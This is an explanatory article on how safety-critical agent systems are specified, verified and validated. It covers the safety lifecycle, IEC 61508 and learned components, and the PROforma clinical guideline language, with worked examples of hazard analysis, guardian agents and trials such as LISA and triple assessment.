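# Combining software engineering with agent design: how safety-critical AI systems are specified, built and validated

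## Agents, safety engineering and the basic terms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, reactor shutdown systems and drug pumps. Over several decades, engineers have developed methods for judging such systems before anyone relies on them: written requirements, a search for hazards, testing, mathematical proof, and review by people who did not build the system. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. Since the 1990s, engineers have tried to build agents using these methods. The methods are hard to apply to agents because they were developed for machines whose designers decided in advance what the machine would do in each situation, while an agent's designers leave some of those decisions to the agent.

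An imaginary hospital pump delivers morphine after surgery. In its ordinary form, a nurse sets a rate and the pump holds it. To turn it into an agent, its builders add sensors for breathing rate, blood oxygen and heart rate, a button for the patient to press when in pain, and a program that decides every minute how much morphine to give. The goal is to keep pain low without dangerously slowing the patient's breathing, which is how a morphine overdose kills. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the report of a research seminar in Germany, describes autonomous systems as following a pattern of sense, understand, decide and act. The pump goes through that cycle once a minute.

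### Why an agent is hard to check

Suppose each of the three sensors can return 100 different values. There are then a million possible sets of readings and, at one set per minute, 10^60 possible ten-minute sequences. Most of those sequences make no medical sense, but nobody has a list of the ones that do, and no test programme could cover even a small fraction of them.

The same readings can also lead to different doses, because each dose depends on what the pump gave earlier and on its running estimate of how strongly the patient reacts to morphine. Testing a freshly started pump with one set of readings therefore reveals very little about how it will behave after running all night. Some agents, called BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents, store this internal state as explicit beliefs, goals and adopted plans that people can read, while others store it as numbers without labels.

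Testing also requires a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether a result is correct. Arithmetic is enough to check a calculator. The pump is harder to check because two experienced anaesthetists might choose different doses for the same patient and both be right. They would agree much more readily on the limits, so checks on agents rely heavily on properties that all acceptable behaviour must share, such as a ceiling on the hourly dose, and don't try to decide which acceptable dose is best.

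### The safety lifecycle

Engineers conventionally build safety-critical systems by following the safety lifecycle, a fixed sequence of stages from first idea to retirement. This approach has a good record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 consensus study by the US National Academies, cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years without a fatal accident.

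The first step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which a system could contribute to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm. One common technique applies a list of guidewords to each function of the system. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, lists them as none, too much, too little, too early, too late, as well as, part of, opposite, and other than. For the function "deliver the dose", "too early" could mean a second dose given before the first has taken effect, "as well as" could mean an air bubble entering the vein along with the drug, and "other than" could mean a syringe with the wrong drug in it. The team then estimates the risk of each harm, which in this field means the combination of its likelihood and severity, and compares it with the risk that society will tolerate.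 Engineers cannot calculate the tolerable risk, so regulators, companies and the public have to decide it, and their decision varies by use.

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or must never do, and a specification is a set of requirements precise enough to check the system against. "Avoid overdoses" is too vague to check, but "the pump must never deliver more than 6 milligrams in any 60 minutes" and "the pump must stop within 10 seconds if blood oxygen reads below 90 percent" are precise enough. Each requirement traces back to a hazard, so a reviewer can look for hazards that have no requirement.

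In design, the team decides which part of the system will meet each requirement. In a prudent design, the dose-choosing program controls the motor only through a small, separate limiter, which uses its own flow sensor to add up the milligrams delivered and stops the motor at six. Implementation means building the hardware and writing the code. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text by Lundteigen (2026), explains that programmers writing safety functions give up some convenient language features, including pointers and recursion, because they make code hard to check.

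Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that both the system and the specification serve the real need. Engineers often draw the development process as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up through tests of the parts, tests of the whole and trials in use. Each level on the right checks the work of the level opposite. Much of the effort goes into the early stages because errors found late cost far more to fix. The National Academies want a separate team to do the checking. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, because close agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid.

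The results go into a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim for the pump might be that it is acceptably safe for adults recovering from surgery on a ward with a nurse within call. Narrower claims support this one, each with its own evidence, for instance that the limiter holds the 6-milligram ceiling and that nurses reach the bed in time after an alarm. Because the safety case covers only the stated use, the same evidence would not establish that the pump is acceptably safe for children at home.

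Operation is the longest stage. Staff log failures, and engineers compare the observed failure rates with the ones they assumed. A modification can require a return to an earlier stage. Lundteigen points out that changing a threshold, or replacing a sensor with one that has a different measuring range, may mean revising the hazard analysis.

### Meeting the specification and still causing harm

Suppose the pump meets the oxygen requirement by stopping within 10 seconds whenever the reading drops below 90 percent. A nurse connects it to a patient who is breathing extra oxygen through a mask. Morphine slows the patient's breathing and carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, but the extra oxygen keeps the reading high for a long while, so the pump continues dosing and the patient may die. Verification would find nothing wrong, because no part has failed and the pump has met every requirement.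 Validation should have found the fault, through an anaesthetist's review of the specification or a trial with the kind of patient the ward really has.

Reliability is how dependably a system does what its specification requires, while safety is about avoiding harm, whatever the specification requires. A pump whose motor jams twice a week is unreliable, but it is reasonably safe if it stops and sounds an alarm each time and somebody responds. A system can also work as intended and still be unsafe when it meets a situation beyond its abilities. Car engineers have a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448 on "safety of the intended functionality". Agents are especially prone to this kind of failure because people build them for situations that nobody has fully described.

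### Testing, model checking, proof and monitoring

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the results with an oracle. Its great advantage is that it exercises the real system, including its noisy sensors and sticky motor. A failed test proves that a fault exists, but a passed test supports only the case tested and others that closely resemble it. Coverage measures how much of a system's possible behaviour a set of tests exercises. It helps testers find gaps, but tests can run every line of the pump's program without including a patient in an oxygen mask.

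Model checking is automatic exploration of every reachable state of a model or program to see whether a property always holds. Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, a notation for properties over time. An example for the pump is

G (slow_breathing → F stopped)

where G stands for "always", the arrow for "if … then", and F for "eventually". Read aloud, it is: "always, if the patient's breathing is too slow, then eventually the pump is in its stopped state." The model checker either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run that breaks it. The formula also shows how a specification can go wrong, because "eventually" sets no deadline, and a pump that stops an hour later satisfies it. Engineers would add a time limit.

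Model checking cannot verify anything the model leaves out. It also becomes harder as the number of states grows. A model of the limiter with three modes, seven possible dose totals and an alarm that is on or off has 42 states, but ten parts of that size together can have about 1.7 × 10^16.

A deductive proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a property for all inputs, usually with software checking each step. For the limiter, the proof would show that the hourly total is at most 6 milligrams at the start and that no step of the program can raise it above that limit. Unlike exploring states one at a time, a proof can cover infinitely many cases. But it depends on assumptions, in this case that the flow sensor is accurate and that the motor stops when the limiter cuts its power. Troubitsyna and colleagues write that formal methods in general prove safety relative to a context,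 and that describing this context adequately is itself an open problem.

A runtime monitor, such as the limiter, is a separate component that watches a running system and blocks or overrides unsafe actions. It responds to the situation that has arisen, so nobody has to foresee that situation in full, and its builders don't need to understand how the agent chose its dose. However, it can react only to what its sensors detect, and it needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping the pump usually leaves a patient on morphine in pain, but it can kill a patient who is receiving a drug to maintain blood pressure.

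### IEC 61508 and learned components

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, roughly the safety that active electrical, electronic and programmable systems provide. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. The standard divides the lifecycle into 16 phases and requires developers to analyse the hazards, decide which safety functions they need and how dependable each must be, record this in a safety requirements specification, and keep it up to date for as long as the system exists.

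The standard grades dependability in four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to Lundteigen, a function that works continuously or that the system often calls on must have a dangerous failure rate below 10^-5 per hour for SIL 1 and below 10^-8 per hour for SIL 4, the strictest level.

Testing alone cannot establish the higher levels. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 10^-8 per hour, a tester must run the system without a failure until that chance falls to 5 percent, which takes about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years. SIL 1 requires 34 years, which a hundred pumps running in parallel could complete in about four months. The standard therefore supplements its failure-rate targets with rules for hardware, programming languages, tools and working procedures, which grow stricter with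 the level.

Learned components, meaning programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, fit badly into this scheme. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting artificial intelligence at all. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes a milder rule: the software part of the standard marks AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. On either account, the standard offers no help to a developer who wants to use a neural network in a demanding safety function. The label "AI" is also too broad, since standard verification and validation mostly work for software that reasons with explicit symbols and rules, as Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. Machine learning is the difficult case because engineers cannot analyse the inside of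 the trained program, and using statistical evaluation instead is controversial.

The difficulty begins with the specification. Suppose the pump's builders train a component to predict whether a patient's breathing will slow in the next ten minutes. Instead of writing down a rule, they supply records of past patients and their outcomes, and the National Academies describe those examples as the specification. It is always incomplete, and because there is no written rule, engineers can check the program only against more patient cases. If the records come from a university hospital and the pump is used in a rural one, the mix of patients changes and the error rate may rise. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar cases, but its estimated accuracy assumes that future unfamiliar cases will resemble the ones they thought of, and the National Academies found that nobody can check this assumption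 before the system is in use.

The National Academies committee, which described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and excluded chatbots, illustrated the gap with two numbers. The best image classifier it cited was right 97.0 percent of the time on a standard benchmark, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10^-9. The comparison is loose, since the first figure counts pictures and safety standards usually count failures per hour of operation. But the error rates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, so the gap would remain large even if the comparison were off by a wide margin. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close it by themselves.

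Their remedy is to compensate for the component's errors elsewhere in the system, with extra sensors, fault detection, and components that report how uncertain they are so that the system can act more cautiously. For the pump, that would mean giving a smaller dose and calling the nurse whenever the prediction is doubtful. The limiter also helps by preventing the pump from giving 7 milligrams in an hour, whatever the learned component does, but it would not stop a dose of 5 milligrams that is too much for a frail patient.

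The standards are changing slowly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in January 2024, contains guidance but no binding requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. These will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice of the project from the German standards body DIN. IEC registered the text of a third edition of the software part of IEC 61508 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

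## PROforma: an agent language for medical decisions

In the 1990s John Fox and Subrata Das, at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, made an early attempt to build safety-critical agents from explicit symbols and rules, the kind of software best suited to standard verification. They were developing programs to help doctors diagnose patients, choose treatments and carry them out. Their book *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000) describes their method. Fox explained in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001) that they wanted design tools with a formal foundation strong enough to give some guarantees of quality, because doctors were going to use the programs in real patient care. Every statement in a formal language has one exact meaning, whereas two programmers could turn an English instruction such as "consider ultrasound in younger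 women" into different programs.

Medical bodies publish clinical guidelines on the best available practice for a condition, but a busy doctor may have no time to look one up. Bury, Fox and Sutton, in *The PROforma guideline specification language*, cite a US Institute of Medicine estimate that avoidable clinical errors may cause up to 98,000 deaths a year. Some of these errors are wrong decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that interact. Others happen after a correct decision, when staff forget a step or carry it out too late. A useful program therefore had to support both the decision and the plan that followed, which can run for months or years for a cancer patient.

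Fox's group had started with if–then rules, which led to XiPlus, a package for building expert systems. In *The CREDO stack*, a short history of the research, Fox says XiPlus did well commercially but was less effective in medicine. The obvious alternative was statistical decision theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. But doctors seldom know those numbers, and the theory doesn't cover how a person notices that a decision is needed or where the options come from.

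The group eventually combined three fields. The first was logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules in logic and the computer derives the conclusions, so the program has an exact meaning. Agent theory supplied the vocabulary of beliefs, goals and intentions. Software engineering contributed modular design, reusable components, and systematic verification and testing.

### The domino model

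The domino model is Fox and Das's design for an agent that makes decisions and acts on them. It contains beliefs, goals, candidate solutions, commitments, plans and actions, and defines the reasoning that leads from each to the next. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) illustrates the model with a patient, Joan Smith, who is losing weight rapidly for no obvious reason.

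The belief that the patient is losing weight raises a goal, to find the cause. The candidates are the physical and psychological conditions that could explain the weight loss. The agent looks for arguments for and against each candidate, and asks questions or requests tests where it lacks information. It then weighs the arguments and commits to the most convincing explanation, say a gastric ulcer. This becomes a new belief and raises a new goal, to treat the ulcer. The cycle repeats with treatments as the candidates and with arguments about effectiveness, side effects, cost and interactions with other drugs. This time the commitment becomes a plan, which breaks down into actions such as prescribing a drug. The results of these actions come back as new observations, which can lead the agent to change the plan or reverse an earlier decision.

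In this model, an argument is a reason for or against an option, together with the facts that support it. The simplest way to weigh arguments is to count those for an option and subtract the number against it. It is also possible to weigh arguments without numbers. If one reason favours option A, another favours option B, and a third casts doubt on the reason for A, then B is preferable, other things being equal.

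Fox and his co-authors tried the scheme in a simulation that they did not intend to be medically realistic. An agent with knowledge of cardiology has to choose a drug for an elderly woman with a suspected heart attack. According to the agent's knowledge base, aspirin and clopidogrel both relieve pain and prevent clots, and aspirin is also cheap, so the agent provisionally prefers aspirin. Because the condition is dangerous, the agent consults a second agent that specialises in drug safety. The second agent finds gastritis in the patient's records, an inflammation of the stomach lining that aspirin makes worse. The first agent asks for the reasons behind the second agent's advice, adds the new argument to its own, and switches to clopidogrel.

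The example also shows a weakness of just counting arguments. If every argument counts equally, a low price cancels out an inflamed stomach, which no doctor would accept. Designers can weight arguments differently, but they then have to justify the weights, which brings back some of the difficulty of finding numbers.

The agent also needs to know when to stop gathering information. Fox and colleagues propose that it should commit to an option once no further information would change its preference, or once getting the information would be worse than making a wrong decision. An agent can rarely calculate either exactly. In the programs Fox's group built, the designer writes a commitment rule for each option, and the quality of the decision depends heavily on how good that rule is.

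### What the model adds to a rule-based system

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised on antibiotics, consisted of a large set of if–then rules and a general program that applied them. A rule in such a system might be "if the patient has indigestion and is elderly, then gastric ulcer is a possible diagnosis." Each rule is easy to read on its own, but its effect depends on when it applies. Bury and colleagues point out that the same condition can be part of a diagnosis, a requirement for one treatment or a reason to avoid another. Developers have to word each rule so that it applies only at the right moment, and a rule worded for one program can be hazardous in another.

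In the domino model, every rule has a defined job, such as raising a goal, proposing an option or supplying an argument. When rules point in opposite directions, the agent can keep both as arguments for a doctor to see. It also keeps the reasons for each decision, so it can reopen the decision if the patient's condition changes. BDI agents also have beliefs, goals and plans, but a domino agent can hold several tentative beliefs or plans at once and weigh the arguments for each before adopting one.

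None of this proves that arguments lead to more accurate decisions than other methods. Fox and his co-authors compared rule-based, probabilistic and neural-network models of how people decide, and found that the models reproduced human behaviour about equally well. They concluded that a decision-maker's knowledge often matters more than the mechanism that applies it. The stronger reason to use arguments in a safety-critical system is that people can read them.

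### The PROforma language

Fox and Das first turned the domino model into R2L, an extended logic programming language. They also wanted the modules and reusable parts of ordinary software engineering, so R2L evolved into PROforma, which packages the model's reasoning steps as objects called tasks. Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996), in *PROforma*, set out four types:

- A decision contains a set of options, the arguments for and against each, and the commitment rules. It also lists the information that the program must have before anyone commits.
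- A plan contains other tasks, including smaller plans, and can restrict the order in which they run. It can also have conditions for ending successfully or for abandoning the attempt.
- An action is something done outside the program, such as giving an injection.
- An enquiry obtains information from a person, a patient record or a laboratory database.

All four types of task share some attributes. The goal is what the task should achieve, and a trigger is an event that starts it. A precondition must hold before the task can start, and a postcondition describes what will be true after it. Preconditions and postconditions help when a treatment fails, for example when a drug has not lowered a patient's blood pressure. In *Modelling Clinical Goals*, Fox, Alabassi and colleagues outline a repair procedure that searches a library for another task with the same goal, rejects it if its preconditions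 rule it out for this patient, and then checks its postconditions for undesirable consequences. They presented this as an aim for the software, which at the time left the assembly of new plans to people.

A program called an engine runs the finished specification. It tracks the data and the state of every task. Fox lists the possible states as pending, in progress, suspended, terminated and aborted. An arrow from one task to another means that the second cannot start until the first has finished. The second task also needs its preconditions to hold before it can start.

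*The Syntax and Semantics of the PROforma Guideline Modeling Language* (Sutton and Fox, 2003) gives the exact rules an engine needs for moving tasks between states. The rules form an operational semantics, which defines what happens at each step when a program runs. They cover the operations that a user or another program can perform on a running guideline: changing a data value, recommending or making a decision, recording that someone has performed a task, and telling the engine to carry out every change of state that now follows. Without such a definition, each engine could interpret a specification differently, so checking the specification would reveal little about the running program.

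The definition left out goals, and the engines handled them differently. Arezzo, a commercial engine, ended a task when its goal came true and skipped the task if the goal was already true. Tallis, a research toolset from the charity Cancer Research UK, stored goals only as text descriptions. A plan to treat high blood pressure could therefore stop in Arezzo when the pressure returned to normal but continue in Tallis, unless the plan's author had also written a condition for ending it.

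PROforma is narrower than the domino model in ways that make it easier to check. In principle a domino agent can work out new options, but the PROforma engines that Fox and colleagues described in 2013 could only retrieve options from a knowledge base. The language standard did not support learning either. Reviewers can therefore read in advance every option that a PROforma decision could recommend, which is impossible for many other agents. However, the program cannot suggest a treatment that its developers did not think of. The same commitment rule can either recommend an option to a doctor or, if the designers configure the system to act autonomously, commit to the option directly.

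### A worked example: choosing a scan

A small invented specification shows how the parts of PROforma work together. A woman has found a lump in her breast, and the program has to recommend either an ultrasound or a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as the first scan. The medical content comes from two publications. *Palpable breast lumps*, an article on diagnosis, gives ultrasound as the preferred scan for women under 35 and notes that dense breast tissue does not hamper it. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* describes one hospital's protocol, under which women aged 40 or over have a mammogram and those with dense breasts also have an ultrasound.

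The specification is a plan, and its trigger is a doctor's note that the patient has a lump. The plan begins with an enquiry that collects her age and, if she has had a mammogram before, the density of her breast tissue. Age is mandatory, while density may remain unknown. An arrow leads from the enquiry to a decision with four arguments:

| Option | Condition | Effect on the option's total |
|---|---|---|
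| Ultrasound | She is under 35 | +1 |
| Ultrasound | Her breast tissue is known to be dense | +1 |
| Mammogram | She is 40 or over | +1 |
| Mammogram | Her breast tissue is known to be dense | −1 |

The commitment rule is to recommend every option with a total of at least 1.

The first patient is 29 and has never had a mammogram. Only the first condition holds, so ultrasound totals 1 and mammogram 0. The program recommends ultrasound and displays the reason, and the doctor agrees. Two actions come after the decision, "order ultrasound" and "order mammogram". The decision has finished, so both arrows allow the actions to start, but each action has the precondition that the doctor chose that scan, so only the ultrasound order goes ahead. Its result becomes new data for the next decision, which might be whether to take a biopsy.

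The second patient is 46, and an earlier mammogram showed dense tissue. Ultrasound again totals 1. The mammogram gains a point for her age and loses it for her dense tissue, so the program recommends ultrasound alone, but the hospital's protocol calls for both scans. The specification counts dense tissue against the mammogram, when the hospital considers it a reason to add an ultrasound. Deleting the last row corrects the mistake, because both scans then total 1. A radiologist who can't program could find the error by reading the table.

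Real specifications cover much more. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, tested a decision-support system for all of "triple assessment", the physical examination, imaging and tissue sampling that patients with suspected breast cancer usually have in a single visit.

### What can be checked before use

The corrected decision is small enough to check completely. Three age bands (under 35, 35 to 39, and 40 or over) and three possibilities for density (dense, not dense and unknown) make nine cases. The program recommends at least one scan in seven of them. It recommends nothing in the other two, where the woman is aged 35 to 39 and her tissue is not known to be dense. This gap arose because the example combined two publications with different age limits. A model checker would be certain to find it because it goes through every case.

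A similar analysis can find tasks that will never run. If an author adds the action "order MRI scan" but forgets to add MRI to the decision's options, no doctor can choose it, so the action's precondition can never be true. Two tasks that each wait for the other to finish will also never start. Consistency checks look for contradictory conditions, such as a precondition that requires a patient to be both under 35 and over 40, and for arguments that depend on data no enquiry collects.

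These checks are practical because the conditions are usually simple. In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) used PROforma for a system in which pharmacists monitored patients with high blood pressure. They found that the individual decisions needed only arithmetic comparisons and statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". They also noted that PROforma's conditions cannot contain loops or recursion, so evaluating a condition always ends.

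PROforma's designers made automatic consistency checking a requirement in the early 1990s, but the language could not express a property that the pharmacy project needed. The program was supposed to tell each patient to do exactly one of several things, such as seek urgent treatment or return in two, four or eight weeks, and the software that displayed the advice relied on this. Sutton and colleagues found no way in PROforma to state that the actions were mutually exclusive, or to check or enforce this. Engineers can instead state such properties in a separate notation and prove them, which requires a formal semantics for the guideline language. Balser, Duelli and colleagues (2006) wrote a partial semantics for Asbru, another guideline language, during a European project on the quality of medical guidelines.

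### Review by clinicians

Automatic checks cannot detect an age limit that is consistent but medically wrong, so validation requires a medical expert. Fox's group designed PROforma with such experts in mind. Its tasks correspond to things clinicians already talk about, its diagrams show the order of care, and its arguments resemble the pros and cons doctors discuss. On screen, a doctor can open each option to see the arguments for and against it, and open each argument to see its evidence.

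The pharmacy project supports this only in part. Its developers found that arguments worked well as explanations. But when they worked out the guideline on paper with a clinician, they mostly drew diagrams in UML, a general notation for software design, and translated them into PROforma afterwards. PROforma's own diagrams show the tasks and arrows but leave out the options, arguments and preconditions, so a reviewer can see that a patient might have to return in two weeks but not why. The translation also made some explanations harder to produce. An argument for one option is often an argument against another, as with dense tissue in the first version of the scan example, but the author has to write it twice, and someone may later correct one copy and forget the other. This criticism carries some weight because David Sutton, who built the system, was one of the main designers of Tallis.

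PROforma's developers have been more positive about how much clinicians can do themselves. In a later version of *The CREDO stack*, Fox reports that many clinicians have built working models of their own expertise. Martínez-Salvador, writing about medical guideline languages in general, says that encoding a guideline is demanding and requires both clinical and computing skills, and that no language has become a standard.

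In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Fox, Khan and colleagues turned published guidance on the disease into a PROforma model in about three weeks (*Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge*, 2020). The model had 46 data definitions and eight main decisions, including triage, diagnosis and the choice of a management plan. An experienced PROforma modeller did the work with advice from clinicians, so the speed does not show that clinicians could have done it alone.

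In response to clinicians' comments and newly published guidance, the team replaced a single decision about whether a patient needed more urgent care with three decisions in the version for family doctors. They left the diagnosis decision unchanged. Medical knowledge was changing so fast that the model was already out of date when the team described it, and they presented it as a demonstration that was not ready for use with patients. A company that built its own PROforma application for a Liverpool hospital found it much harder to connect the program to the hospital's computer systems than to write the medical model.

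Even a faithful translation of a guideline can carry over a weakness of the original. Fox and colleagues, who identified more than 200 goals in the routine care of breast cancer, observed that most published guidelines do not state the goals behind their recommendations. Guideline writers assume that a trained reader will know what each step is for and will recognise a patient for whom it is inappropriate, but a program can detect such a patient only if somebody has written the exception down.

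## Safety management and clinical trials of PROforma systems

A medical program can work as intended and still give bad advice, for instance if a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses or the hospital lacks the equipment for the recommended treatment. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, complained that developers in their field had thought more about whether their programs worked than about whether they were safe. Their employer, Cancer Research UK, had looked into who would be liable if a program harmed a patient. No court seemed to have decided such a case, but the legal opinion was that suppliers would almost certainly owe a duty of care to patients and doctors, and that disclaimers would give them little protection. A supplier's best defence would be documents showing that it had followed good practice, but there was no agreed standard of good practice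 for this kind of software.

Fox and Thomson proposed a procedure that borrows from the safety lifecycle but has fewer requirements for low-risk programs. They didn't want every developer to use formal specification and proof, because few people have the skills and the cost could discourage companies from building useful medical software. They aimed to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from the power and aerospace industries that the effort spent on reducing a risk should be proportional to it.

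### Four risk levels

Development begins with a short HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), the technique that applies guidewords such as "too early" and "other than" to each function. The result places the program on one of four levels:

- Level 1: following the advice could cause significant, avoidable harm. The program might recommend a contraindicated drug, meaning one that is unsafe for this particular patient.
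- Level 2: the advice should cause no harm, but the program could overlook something that needs treatment, such as a second, unrelated illness.
- Level 3: the program should neither create nor miss a hazard, but it might fail to head off a later problem, for example by not telling other staff about an action already taken.
- Level 4: the team can find no way in which using or misusing the program would affect anyone's health.

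A program on level 4 needs only ordinary quality control, including a written quality plan, recorded tests and approval by an independent person. Programs on the other three levels also need a separate safety lifecycle with a full hazard study. Fox and Thomson called their levels tentative, and they are much looser than the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, which set numerical failure rates. Fox and Thomson's levels sort programs by the kind of mistake they could make, but an overlooked illness on level 2 can be as deadly as a wrong drug on level 1. If the short study used to assign levels wrongly places a program on level 4, that program never gets the full hazard study.

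### One hazard from study to safety case

A program might recommend antibiotics to family doctors for chest infections. Applying "other than" to the function "recommend a suitable antibiotic", the team realises that the program could recommend amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, to a patient allergic to penicillin. The reaction could be fatal, so the program belongs on level 1.

In Fox and Thomson's procedure, every hazard creates a safety obligation that the designers must meet in how they build the program. Here the obligation might be that the program must never recommend a penicillin to a patient with a known penicillin allergy, and must not recommend any antibiotic until someone has answered the allergy question. To meet the first requirement, the designers have to write a commitment rule that excludes penicillins for these patients whatever the total of arguments for and against them,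 because counting arguments alone could let a low price cancel out an allergy. They can meet the second by making the allergy question mandatory in PROforma.

The tests must then show that the program meets the obligation. One test patient has the allergy, while every other argument favours amoxicillin. For another, the allergy question is unanswered. A third has a record of a bad reaction to Augmentin, a brand-name drug that contains amoxicillin. A program that looks only for the word "penicillin" would fail the last test, and the team would have to add a list of drugs and their ingredients.

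The safety case records how the team searched for hazards, which obligations it found, what it changed in the design and why it considers the changes sufficient. Fox and Thomson wanted users to be able to open a summary within the program and get the full document on request. For the antibiotic program, the document would have to state that the software can't detect an allergy that nobody has recorded. A reminder to ask the patient again would reduce this risk but not remove it.

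After release, developers can restrict a program to registered doctors. They can also have it log all data and decisions, as a flight recorder does, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident or near miss.

### Why medical knowledge cannot be proved correct

Fox and Thomson conceded that nobody can prove a program's medical knowledge to be clinically complete or objectively correct. At best, that knowledge reflects current professional and scientific opinion, which keeps changing and often rests on limited evidence that experts interpret differently. Research regularly finds that an accepted treatment is useless or even harmful.

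The antibiotic program could pass every automatic consistency check and still recommend a drug that no longer works against the local bacteria. To catch such errors, Fox and Thomson relied on review by other experts, trials on standard cases, explanations that doctors can read, and an easy way for users to report problems. They called for quality control at least as strict as that for medical journals and textbooks.

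Whether users see a PROforma system's explanations depends on whoever releases it. The symptom checker on the NHS Choices website used PROforma, so it could have displayed the arguments behind its advice, but Fox and Khan report in *From decision support systems to autonomous agents* that its designers seem to have decided the public did not need to see them.

The standard for a correct recommendation also varies from place to place. *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* tested Watson for Oncology, a system unrelated to PROforma that IBM developed with an American cancer centre, on 213 past breast cancer cases at a London hospital. The type of treatment it recommended matched the London specialists' choice in 70 percent of cases. When the researchers allowed for four differences between American and British practice, agreement rose to 89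 percent. Most of the apparent mistakes were therefore recommendations that fitted American practice.

### Guardian agents

A hazard study covers only the situations that people anticipate when preparing it. Fox and Thomson therefore suggested that some programs include "guardian" functions, which monitor the program in use, flag unusual events, and can intervene if a decision looks inappropriate or if nobody has acted on a hazard. A guardian is a kind of runtime monitor, but its task is harder than that of the morphine pump's limiter because it must assess whether a treatment is safe for a particular patient.

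In *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, Modgil and Fox give this job to a separate agent that uses arguments to reason about safety and exchanges them with the agents planning the treatment. They draw on computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argument, in which some arguments defeat others and an agent can accept an argument if it has an acceptable answer to every argument that defeats it.

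Suppose a treatment agent proposes amoxicillin because it works against the likely bacteria. The guardian objects that the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, which defeats the proposal. If the treatment agent has no answer, it must choose another antibiotic. But if it can reply that a specialist later tested the patient and found no allergy, that defeats the objection, and the original proposal becomes acceptable again.

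A fixed rule against penicillins for anyone with a recorded allergy would have blocked the drug either way. The exchange avoids a needless refusal but creates a new hazard, because the guardian withdraws a correct objection if the test result belongs to another patient. Designers have to decide which objections the guardian may withdraw and on what evidence, and each exception makes the guardian's behaviour harder to verify.

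In *Towards a canonical framework for designing agents to support healthcare organisations* (2006), Fox, Glasspool and colleagues say that earlier agents from Fox's group could send one another messages but could not use the reasoning behind their decisions in those messages. They describe another use of argument between agents in CARREL, a Spanish system under development for organ transplants. Normally, experts at the donor's hospital decide alone whether an organ is usable, so some organs go to waste. In CARREL, an agent for the donor's hospital can argue that an organ is unusable, agents for possible recipients can argue that it would suit their patients, and a mediator weighs the arguments.

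Modgil and Fox's work was mainly theoretical and centred on an invented medical scenario. Layered checking has since reappeared in medical systems built on language models. In one of these, *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), the layers of agents absorbed up to 24 percent of individual agents' errors.

### Trials of PROforma programs

The clinical evidence comes from trials of complete programs that had no guardian agents. *PROforma guidelines and care pathways* (Fox, Patkar and colleagues, 2006) reported significant benefits in all eight studies it summarised.

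LISA advises on chemotherapy for children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. After the initial treatment, these children take drugs for two to three years, and doctors adjust the doses every week according to blood counts and complicated rules. In the trial, 36 clinicians each chose doses for eight simulated cases, four with LISA and four with paper records and guidance. Without LISA they made errors in 54 of 144 prescriptions, or about 37 percent, and with it they made none. They deliberately overrode the rules seven times with LISA and six times without it, so the program did not stop them from using their own judgement. Novices decided faster with LISA, and experts decided more slowly.

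The comparison gave LISA an advantage because the protocol supplied both the program's rules and the scoring standard, so a doctor who accepted every recommendation would get a perfect score. The trial therefore measured how well LISA helped doctors follow the protocol, not whether children did better. Fox and colleagues called the result indicative, not definitive, because the cases were retrospective. Cancer Research UK's *LISA set to transform childrens cancer care* (2003) reported that doctors at a small number of British clinics had piloted the system and liked it. The researchers later included LISA in a prospective trial, which follows patients during treatment.

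The trial of triple assessment, by Patkar and colleagues, covered four linked decisions: the patient's genetic risk, which scans to order, which biopsy to take, and what to do next. Of 36 breast specialists invited, 24 took part. Each worked through five simulated patients with the program's advice and five without it, and half the group had the advice first, to cancel out any effect of practice. This gave 120 patient journeys in each condition:

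| Journeys containing at least one | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the guidelines | 60 | 16 |
| Potentially critical error | 16 | 1 |
| Potentially critical error after which the patient was sent home | 10 | 1 |

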